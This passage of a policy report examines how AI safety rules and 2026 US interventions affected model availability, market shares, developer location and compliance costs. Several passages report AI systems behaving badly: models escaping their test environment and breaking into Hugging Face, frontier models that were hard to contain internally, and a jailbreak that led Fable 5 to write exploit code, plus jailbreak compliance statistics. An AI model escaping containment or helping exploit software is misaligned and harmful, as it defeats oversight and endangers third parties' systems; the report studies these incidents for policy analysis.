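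The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers who knew this technique, though Anthropic had an interest in that result.

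The administration's concern seems to have gone beyond one technique. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they had to buy credits to use it. Fable 5 was therefore more restricted after its return, which would complicate any comparison of its use before and after the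 withdrawal.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners it had told the government about. OpenAI objected to making this kind of release "the long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from users. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

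The public therefore waited 13 days and could use OpenAI's older models in the meantime. This delay is a better guide than the Fable 5 withdrawal to what a short review before release might do, because customers didn't lose a model they were already using.

Commentators with different politics describe these interventions as a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens any developer that refuses a "voluntary" request. It adds that the administration reportedly finished its framework for testing new models in early August but did not publish it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Transformer accepts that dangerous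 models may need a licence, but calls this the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and acts after a model has been released.

The White House denies that it is licensing models. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", an official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That is a fair description of the June 2 order, but the government used export controls against Anthropic, and the order's disclaimer does not limit those. OpenAI described its own restrictions as voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted, and it may have been legally free to refuse them, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best model in an evening.

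### What happened on OpenRouter

The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies through a single connection. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on the website yage.ai, used OpenRouter's data to calculate each company's share of the text that users sent to models, measured in tokens. Fable 5 was available for only part of the week of June 9–15, and not at all in the next two weeks.

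| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change since June 9–15, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Zhipu (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
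| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that most of Anthropic's lost share went to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Zhipu released in mid-June, but the figures don't establish that. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points from its peak, but only 1.5 points from its level in the week before Fable 5 came out. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that had not withdrawn anything, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks.

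Total traffic was also growing. Anthropic's volume fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the launch to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, still about a fifth more than in the first week. If it had kept its peak share, it would have handled about 1 trillion more tokens in the last week. GLM-5.2 handled about 2.1 trillion that week, so even if every token Anthropic lost went to GLM-5.2, more than half of that model's use came from elsewhere. Measured against its early June share, Anthropic's losses could explain less than a quarter of GLM-5.2's use.

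The drop was small, probably because most of Anthropic's customers on OpenRouter were using its older models. Digital Today lists Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4 among OpenRouter's ten most-used models in the week to June 15, and the directive affected none of them. Few companies could have built Fable 5 into their products in three days. Losing a model they had depended on for a year would disrupt companies far more.

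The figures are also rough. The table's zeros for Zhipu seem to leave out its older GLM-5.1, which had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the total. *Quantitative Analysis* puts total traffic in the week of the launch at 29 trillion tokens, while OpenRouter reported 47.1 trillion for the week to June 15, according to Digital Today. The weekly shares end before Fable 5 returned, so they don't show whether customers came back.

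An abrupt security order is a poor guide to the effects of safety compliance costs. A developer that learns of a rule a year ahead can do the required work and keep selling its product, perhaps at a slightly higher price. Anthropic had to stop serving its customers the same day, without knowing what would satisfy the government. That should drive away more customers than ordinary compliance costs would. But Anthropic said from the start that it was trying to restore access, so many customers who would have switched after a permanent withdrawal may have waited.

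### A shift that was already under way

GLM-5.2 came out at a good time for Zhipu. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that the company launched it one day after Fable 5 went offline. *Quantitative Analysis* records the announcement on June 16 and the release of the weights on June 17. Whichever date is used, Zhipu must have done most of the training before the directive. The withdrawal may have changed how much attention the model got, but it didn't cause Zhipu to build it.

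GLM-5.2 would probably have gained users anyway, since its price per token was about a tenth of Fable 5's. Its price advantage over some rivals was smaller per task than per token, because it used more than twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2's daily token volume on Vercel, another platform for developers, grew about 27-fold in its first full week, and its number of customers grew about 80-fold, according to Quartz (2026). Both increases are measured from the launch, when hardly anyone was using the model.

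An earlier Chinese release had a similar effect without any US government action. *Quantitative Analysis* cites RAND data showing that Chinese models' share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek releasing R1 in early 2025.

American companies were also moving to Chinese models well before June. Quartz reports that Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, but more than 30% in every week from February 8, 2026, with a peak of 46% by early July. Across all OpenRouter customers, Chinese models already had 61% of the traffic among the ten most popular models in February, according to *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026).

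The Chinese share among American companies kept rising after Fable 5 returned, reaching 58% by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026), and later 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. If the loss of Fable 5 had driven this shift, the share should have levelled off or fallen once the model was back. The withdrawal could still have contributed if it led companies to keep a second supplier ready. But Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released its powerful Kimi K3 that summer, which is an obvious alternative explanation for the later rise.

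Price explains more of the shift. Quartz reports that an OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, finds that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60% since March as customers have moved to cheaper models. Digital Today reports that several American companies had also stopped charging a flat rate, which can make heavy use more expensive.

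OpenRouter's customers are atypical because they chose a service that makes switching easy. Fortune (2026) reports that only 6.1% of businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp paid for a platform offering open-weight and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. A bank that has spent months on a security review of Claude will probably switch more slowly than a programmer who can select another model from a menu.

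### Claims of switching

Much of the other evidence people cite for displacement doesn't measure use. Zhipu's share price rose after Fable 5 went offline, which shows that investors expected the company to benefit. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and the Beijing firm 360 Security launched products as alternatives to Anthropic's models in late June. These launches don't show how many customers left Anthropic.

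*Quantitative Analysis* describes individual programmers who tried GLM-5.2. Some finished projects with it over a weekend for $20, while others complained that it kept doubting itself and going in circles. Two coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code, added GLM-5.2 on the day of its release, but that doesn't show how many of their users tried it. None of these accounts names a company that replaced Fable 5 with a rival's model because of the directive. One analyst, Poe Zhao, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send only some of their work to GLM-5.2.

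In July, nearly 200 start-ups urged the Trump administration not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, warning that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Their letters came from a new group called the Little Tech Association, whose signatories include Y Combinator, a prominent investor in start-ups. They were objecting to a possible ban, not to the loss of Fable 5 a month earlier. The letters suggest that many small companies already depended on Chinese models, although companies lobbying against a ban have a reason to exaggerate the damage it would do.

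Some users who tried GLM-5.2 in June may have moved to a less careful developer. Usage figures can't show whether Zhipu is less careful, because they don't cover how it tests its models. A government would also find the move hard to reverse, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

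## Would frontier development move abroad or out of public view?

No leading AI developer is known to have moved abroad to escape safety rules, and most would gain little by moving, because the main rules cover companies that sell in a jurisdiction even if they are based elsewhere. The greater concerns are that foreign competitors will catch up while a rule slows American developers, or that American developers will use their strongest models only internally, where fewer rules apply.

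### The case that rules drive developers away

In August 2024, California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. In a letter to Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, OpenAI (2024) said it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

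OpenAI then warned more broadly that China could profit from differences between rules. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), called this "regulatory arbitrage" in a submission to the White House. States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so only the American ones would bear the compliance costs. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) added that California might create an AI version of its Environmental Quality Act, which critics blame for delaying construction.

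The argument about China is stronger because it doesn't depend on any developer relocating. An American developer could obey the law and release its model late, while a Chinese developer ignored the law and published a model that anyone could download. Customers would then switch to the Chinese model, as e-cigarette users switched to unauthorised disposables.

### What ties a developer to a place

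Computing power is fairly easy to move within the United States. xAI has its main office in Palo Alto, California, but its data centres are around Memphis, Tennessee. Mississippi officials announced in January 2026 that the company would spend $20 billion on another one nearby, according to Fortune (2026). Moving computing power abroad is harder, because American export controls restrict which countries can buy the best AI chips, and a large data centre needs a lot of electricity. A shortage of electricity might push developers out of the US even without safety rules. Anthropic told the government in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas if it didn't address their energy needs, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

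Researchers are harder to move than chips. In March 2026, AI companies occupied about 7% of San Francisco's office space, compared with 4% in San Jose and less than 1% in New York, according to property firm JLL (The Real Deal, 2026). A developer that left the area would lose some of its staff to the companies that stayed. Access to capital is less of a reason to stay, since investors can fund a company in Texas as easily as one in California.

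The location of a developer's customers matters most for safety rules. A market-access rule binds anyone who sells into a territory, so a developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still have to follow the EU's rules unless it gave up its EU customers. If those customers brought in $500 million a year in profit, leaving would make financial sense only if compliance cost more than that. The paperwork would cost far less, although delays and fines could add much more to the bill.

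Such a rule gives a developer no reason to move its staff, but it can be a reason to withhold a product. Meta, for example, withheld some of its Llama models from users in Europe but did not move its researchers.

### Has anyone left California?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and AI companies have kept expanding in the state. By August they had committed to another 2.4 million square feet of San Francisco office space that year, bringing their total to 8.5 million, according to CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco Office Inventory*. OpenAI and Anthropic had each leased about 1 million square feet in the city over two years, according to Fortune (2026).

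xAI was the likeliest to go. Its founder, Elon Musk, moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas in 2021, frustrated by California's pandemic lockdowns. In July 2024 he said he would move SpaceX and the social network X there too, because of a California law about pupils' gender identity. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so a company based in Texas now owns it. But xAI's main research site is still in Palo Alto, where it added about 100,000 square feet in early 2026, according to the business directory Komo. Tesla also kept its engineering headquarters in Palo Alto after its move, Fortune (2024) notes. A company can change its official address without moving the people who build its products.

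Developers are also growing in other places that regulate them. Anthropic had fewer than 500 employees in New York City at the start of 2026 and expected more than 1,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), although the state's frontier law applies from January 2027. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) that Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for more office space in Dublin, which is in the EU.

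These leases show that SB 53 has not caused an exodus, but not how much faster the companies would have grown without it. They also leave out start-ups that chose another state from the beginning. SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, so OpenAI's 2024 warning about the earlier bill remains untested.

OpenAI has since changed its position. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026) but now supports that law and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. In September 2026 it endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, attributes the change on some of these bills to the recent jump in AI capabilities. He still wants federal rules to avoid "driving innovation overseas", but evidently doesn't expect the state laws to drive it there.

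### The Brussels effect

Strict rules in one large market can change products elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect" in the EU's case. Companies may sell a product that meets EU rules in other countries too, because that is cheaper than making two versions (the de facto effect), or other governments may copy the EU's law (the de jure effect). Bradford has documented the de facto effect in areas such as environmental standards, product safety and data protection, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*.

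Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI before the EU had finished its AI Act. They expect a de facto effect under five conditions:

- The EU market is large enough, and multinational companies supply enough of it, that they would rather comply than leave.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' rules. Otherwise there would be nothing to spread.
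- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying when compliance makes the product more expensive or less useful.
- Making a separate version for the rest of the world costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The last condition varies most between AI rules. If a rule affects an early stage of development, a company that wants two versions must split the project early and maintain both, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". For a frontier model, that could mean paying for two training runs. Following a rule about labels or features in only one region costs less.

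Tests for dangerous capabilities should therefore spread easily beyond the EU, because a developer that has tested a model for the EU already has the results when it releases the model elsewhere. Filters that block dangerous requests may spread less reliably, because a developer could switch them off outside Europe. But it would have little commercial reason to do so if the filters added only 1% to its computing costs, as Anthropic's newest ones do.

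Siegmann and Anderljung thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and possible for general-purpose models. They also raised the possibility of a "California effect", in which the state's AI rules influence federal law. So far, California has influenced other states. Its SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

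A company that already follows one set of rules has a reason to want other jurisdictions' rules to match. In his 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be one of the ways EU rules would spread.

### Who refused the EU's Code

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in summer 2025, according to Euronews (2025). Meta refused, arguing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese companies were on the first list, TechInformed reports, and none were on the list the European Commission was publishing in September 2026.

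A developer can refuse the Code and still operate in Europe. Meta refused it but must still obey the AI Act and prove its compliance some other way. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk while calling the rest of the Code "overreach", which is evidence against the idea that safety duties drive developers away.

OpenAI's record is another reason to treat threats to leave with caution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was the first American AI company to announce it would sign the Code.

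Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that the Act also covers Chinese developers if they supply the European market. Nagrath objects that the burden still falls mostly on American companies, which receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, compared with 0.03% for Chinese companies. Chinese developers can therefore spend more on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

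The traffic figures support Nagrath's claim about who pays, but they also show that Chinese chatbots have gained little in Europe. The figures probably understate the use of Chinese models, because European companies can download open-weight models and run them under their own brands. In Germany, 2% of companies that use AI rely on DeepSeek and 1% on Alibaba's Qwen, while more than 76% rely on American models.

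### Are Chinese developers less careful?

China also regulates AI, in one respect more strictly than the United States does. It has required internet platforms to register their algorithms since 2022. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have also had to complete a security assessment. The final 2023 rules dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, according to Abiri. But *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that officials began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them, which in practice turned registration into a kind of licence.

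These checks mainly concern the content of a model's answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions about risks such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. When testers draw 1,000 at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The standard mentions biological weapons and AI that copies itself as long-term concerns but sets no test for either, so a model could pass China's review and still help someone build a biological weapon.

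Outside tests have found weaker safeguards in Chinese models than in the best American ones. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre compared DeepSeek's models with several from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but a slight bias would not explain a gap this large.

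However, American models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. In January 2025, Cisco attacked several models with 50 harmful prompts each. The attack worked every time on DeepSeek's R1, 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview. On this test, a customer who moved to R1 lost much of their protection if they came from o1-preview but almost none if they came from Llama.

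Both tests cover models that have since been replaced, so they are only a rough guide to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. They also measure only how easily users can get past a model's safeguards. Most people never make a malicious request, and a less capable model gives less help to those who do, so harm need not be proportional to the compliance rates in the government's test. If it were, the DeepSeek model would be about 12 times as harmful per unit of use, and a leakage rate above 9% could cancel a rule's benefits.

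Company practices also overlap between countries. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored in the C range, while the American companies xAI and Meta scored in the D range along with the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. A more recent edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

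Disclosed accidents are a poor way to compare developers. KQED reported in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed cases of a model escaping its test environment. Other developers may have had similar failures and not disclosed them.

### The argument over "mutually assured deregulation"

Fear of careless foreign developers can become a reason to drop safety rules at home. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes every country less safe. Dropping the rules makes sense only if extra speed gives a country a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and being ahead makes the country more secure.

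Abiri disputes each assumption. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained through deregulation may not last. Clear rules can also help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. If each country removes its safeguards to stay ahead, competitors soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities, and nobody has prepared for them. Each government can cite the other to justify deregulating. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

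The opposite view is common in Washington. Senator Ted Cruz wants the US to beat China by innovating faster and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". People who agree with Cruz have reasonable answers to Abiri. The 9% and 2% figures compare test scores, which don't show how many months apart the two countries are. Even a short lead could be valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader's advantage would then grow. And Tesla and BYD gained from rules that were harder on their established competitors, as OpenAI feared Chinese developers would.

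If others can imitate new capabilities within months, a rule that binds only American developers can delay a danger by only months. Abiri's argument is therefore strongest for protections that work no matter who built the model, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. One of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September would require such checks.

### How much waiting would cost the lead?

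How much a delay hurts the leading developers depends on how far behind the followers are. Dario Amodei suggested in November 2026 that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, from any country, lagged by about three months on average.

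The table shows how much of each lead would remain if the American developers stopped completely during the wait and all developers otherwise advanced at the same speed.

| Lead before the wait | After 60 days | After 90 days | 90-day waits needed to use up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (average for open-weight models) | 1 month | None | 1 |
| 4 months (smallest Chinese gap) | 2 months | 1 month | 2 |
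| 7 months (average Chinese gap) | 5 months | 4 months | 3 |
| 14 months (largest Chinese gap) | 12 months | 11 months | 5 |

A single release delay would usually leave American developers ahead of Chinese ones, but repeated delays might not. The public's 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 would use up only about 6% of a seven-month lead. Estimates of the lead predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it could now be smaller.

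The leader can wait longer without losing its lead if it develops models faster than its followers. Suppose it spends six months developing each generation and then waits three. It keeps its lead if it works at least 1.5 times as fast as the followers during those six months, because it then makes at least as much progress in six months as they make in nine. With a 60-day wait, 1.33 times as fast is enough.

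This kind of speed-up may already be happening. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If the followers had not sped up, Anthropic could wait 90 days in every cycle and still pull further ahead. But the followers can use AI in their own research too, so Anthropic's relative advantage is probably smaller.

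The table may also overstate the loss. Researchers could keep working with older models during a wait. Followers learn from leading models by studying them and training on their answers, so a later release might slow them down too. If a rule made all American developers wait, none would lose ground to another.

Waiting cannot keep a capability scarce for long. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. During a 90-day wait, the cost would fall by almost half. These are the costs of running a model, not training one, but once someone releases a capable model's weights, smaller groups need to pay only to run it.

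A wait is therefore most useful if somebody uses the time to prepare. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes a "defenders window", a limited period when companies can use the best AI to strengthen important systems before attackers have anything similar. A 90-day wait would help if hospitals and power companies could use the new model during that time to fix their software. If nobody had access, they would have to prepare for the model's abilities without using it.

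### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model leaves the company free to use that model internally. If a law required three months of testing before release, the developer could let its own researchers use the model on the first day, and might have a better one by the time the tests were finished. The more time and money a release takes, the more attractive internal use becomes by comparison, so the rule could push frontier development out of public view even if no developer moved abroad.

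Internal use exposes fewer people to a model, but the model may have weaker filters than a public product and access to the company's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities without the filters that stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models, including one it had not released, escaped the test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. A law that covered only public releases would not have applied to the unreleased model.

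Developers may increasingly keep their best models to themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The employees were worried about danger rather than compliance costs, so the report doesn't show that safety rules are driving models out of view.

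That same month, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described growing fears that AI would soon be able to train a more powerful successor by itself, which some people expected as early as the summer of 2027. If this happened inside a company, the most dangerous step would come before any release.

SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, and must explain in its published framework how it manages those risks, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the legislature removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

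The duty to report incidents is narrower. KQED explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

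OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models break into during tests. OpenAI also introduced a compulsory alignment test for its GPT-6 Astra model, which checks for behaviour that conflicts with human intentions before wider internal use. The test is OpenAI's own policy, and no law requires its competitors to adopt it.

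Keeping a model internal for long is expensive because the developer goes without revenue it needs to pay for the next one. A competitor might also release something similar in the meantime. A developer would still hold a model back if it thought the model was too dangerous to sell, or if using it for research was worth more than the sales.

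## Do compliance costs favour large firms?

Compliance costs usually favour large firms, because much of the work costs the same however much a firm sells. California, New York and Illinois largely avoid this in their frontier AI laws by exempting small developers. The EU has no such exemption for high-risk applications. But for a company that wants to train a frontier model, computing power is a far bigger obstacle than compliance.

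### How a fixed cost keeps newcomers out

Suppose an established company and a start-up sell similar software, and a new rule costs each of them $5 million a year. The established company has 10 million customers, so it pays 50 cents per customer. The start-up expects 200,000 customers, so it would pay $25 per customer. If it expected to earn $20 from each customer before this cost, it won't launch.

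The established company may even gain from the rule. If the start-up would have taken $8 million a year of its profit, keeping the start-up out saves the company more than the $5 million it spends on compliance. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". The effect is weaker if the cost grows in proportion to sales, as the cost of screening users' requests does, and stronger if established firms don't have to comply at all.

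Customers can add to large firms' advantage. A website that could be fined for its supplier's mistakes may prefer the biggest supplier because it expects that supplier to have better lawyers.

### Websites and their suppliers

Much of the evidence on digital markets comes from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It affected more than 20 million firms, according to Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The law has no minimum firm size, so its effects show what can happen when small firms are covered along with large ones.

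In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 websites while appearing to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. The average site used 14.5 suppliers before the GDPR took effect and about two fewer one week later. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so the law is almost certainly the cause.

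They measured concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and 100 equal suppliers score 100. Across all suppliers, the score rose 17% in a week, from 146 to 171. The table shows the four largest categories. The last column covers sites that had used both the dominant supplier and a rival, then dropped one.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site after a week | Concentration before | Concentration after a week | Change in concentration by end of 2018 | How often sites kept the dominant supplier |
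|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | 348 | 436 | +6.3% | Google, 98.9% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | 1,892 | 1,936 | −1.5% | Google, 74.3% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | 4,116 | 4,355 | −0.2% | Google, 93.5% |
| Social media | −11.5% | 4,251 | 4,412 | −3.6% | Facebook, 87.2% |

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Among the other suppliers, concentration fell by 6%. Small suppliers are very unlikely to have gone bankrupt within a week, so the increase seems to reflect websites choosing the suppliers they considered safest more than the effect of a fixed cost.

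By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers per site and overall concentration had returned to their old levels, although advertising was still more concentrated than before. The effect may have been temporary, or websites may have become less careful about complying because regulators issued no major fines over these practices until December 2020. The rebound is therefore weak evidence about a law that regulators enforce from the start.

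### Missing apps and missing start-ups

The GDPR seems to have discouraged new apps as well as removing old ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch a finished app.

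Few people used the apps that disappeared, so losing them probably did little harm. The missing launches matter more. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so higher costs also deter some launches that would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as launches did, which is close to what would happen if success were pure luck. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR will eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

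That estimate depends on how much of the fall the GDPR caused. The law covers any app with European users, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which makes a clean-up by Google an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a worldwide slowdown in the app business. The main results are for apps rather than companies, so a large developer's neglected app counts the same as a start-up's only product.

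Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the US from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR, monthly deals in the EU fell 26.1% relative to the US, according to INFORMS (2021), the association that published their paper. The drop was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals.

Comparing the EU with the US can exaggerate the loss. If an investor chose Boston over Berlin because of the GDPR, the EU would have one deal fewer and the US one more, so the gap would grow by two. But comparing the EU with the rest of the world instead gave similar results. The drop for the youngest ventures is only slightly larger than the average, which suggests that the GDPR discouraged investment in European technology companies generally, and in new ones somewhat more.

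American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or fund them alone, as Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* A lead investor evaluates a company and organises the other investors, so a young company that loses its lead can lose the others' money too.

### What the GDPR cost firms of different sizes

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measures the burden more directly, using a cloud-computing provider's records to compare EU firms with similar American ones from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than if they had followed the American trend.

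The researchers inferred from this change in the mix of data and computing how much more expensive data had become. In the 2026 revision, they estimate an average increase of 22%, with increases of about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

The smallest firms therefore had twice the increase, but it applied to such a small part of their spending that few would close over the difference. In the software industry, the GDPR raised the cost of data by 28%, which raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3%. That combined cost is about 12% of what software firms spend on production, so their total costs rose by about 0.6%. In manufacturing, total costs rose by 0.1%.

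However, the estimate covers only costs that vary with a firm's output. It leaves out one-off expenses, such as hiring a lawyer to write a privacy policy, which should hurt small firms most. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. By those figures, a large firm pays about 41 times as much as a smaller one, which would be a smaller share of its revenue if it earned, say, 100 times as much.

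### Cement after the Clean Air Act amendments

None of the GDPR studies shows that established firms earned more because of the law. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) offers some evidence that environmental regulation had this effect in the American cement industry.

Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers sell most of it within 200 miles of the plant, and a typical regional market has about four firms. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require all cement plants to get an operating permit and new plants to pass a strict environmental certification as well. Firms entered regional markets 15 times in the 1980s, but only four times in the years after the amendments.

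Ryan inferred the cost of entry from firms' behaviour. If a new plant would have been profitable to run and nobody built one, building it must have been expensive. By this method, the average cost of entering a market rose 22%, from $183 million to $223 million. The cost of running an existing plant barely changed.

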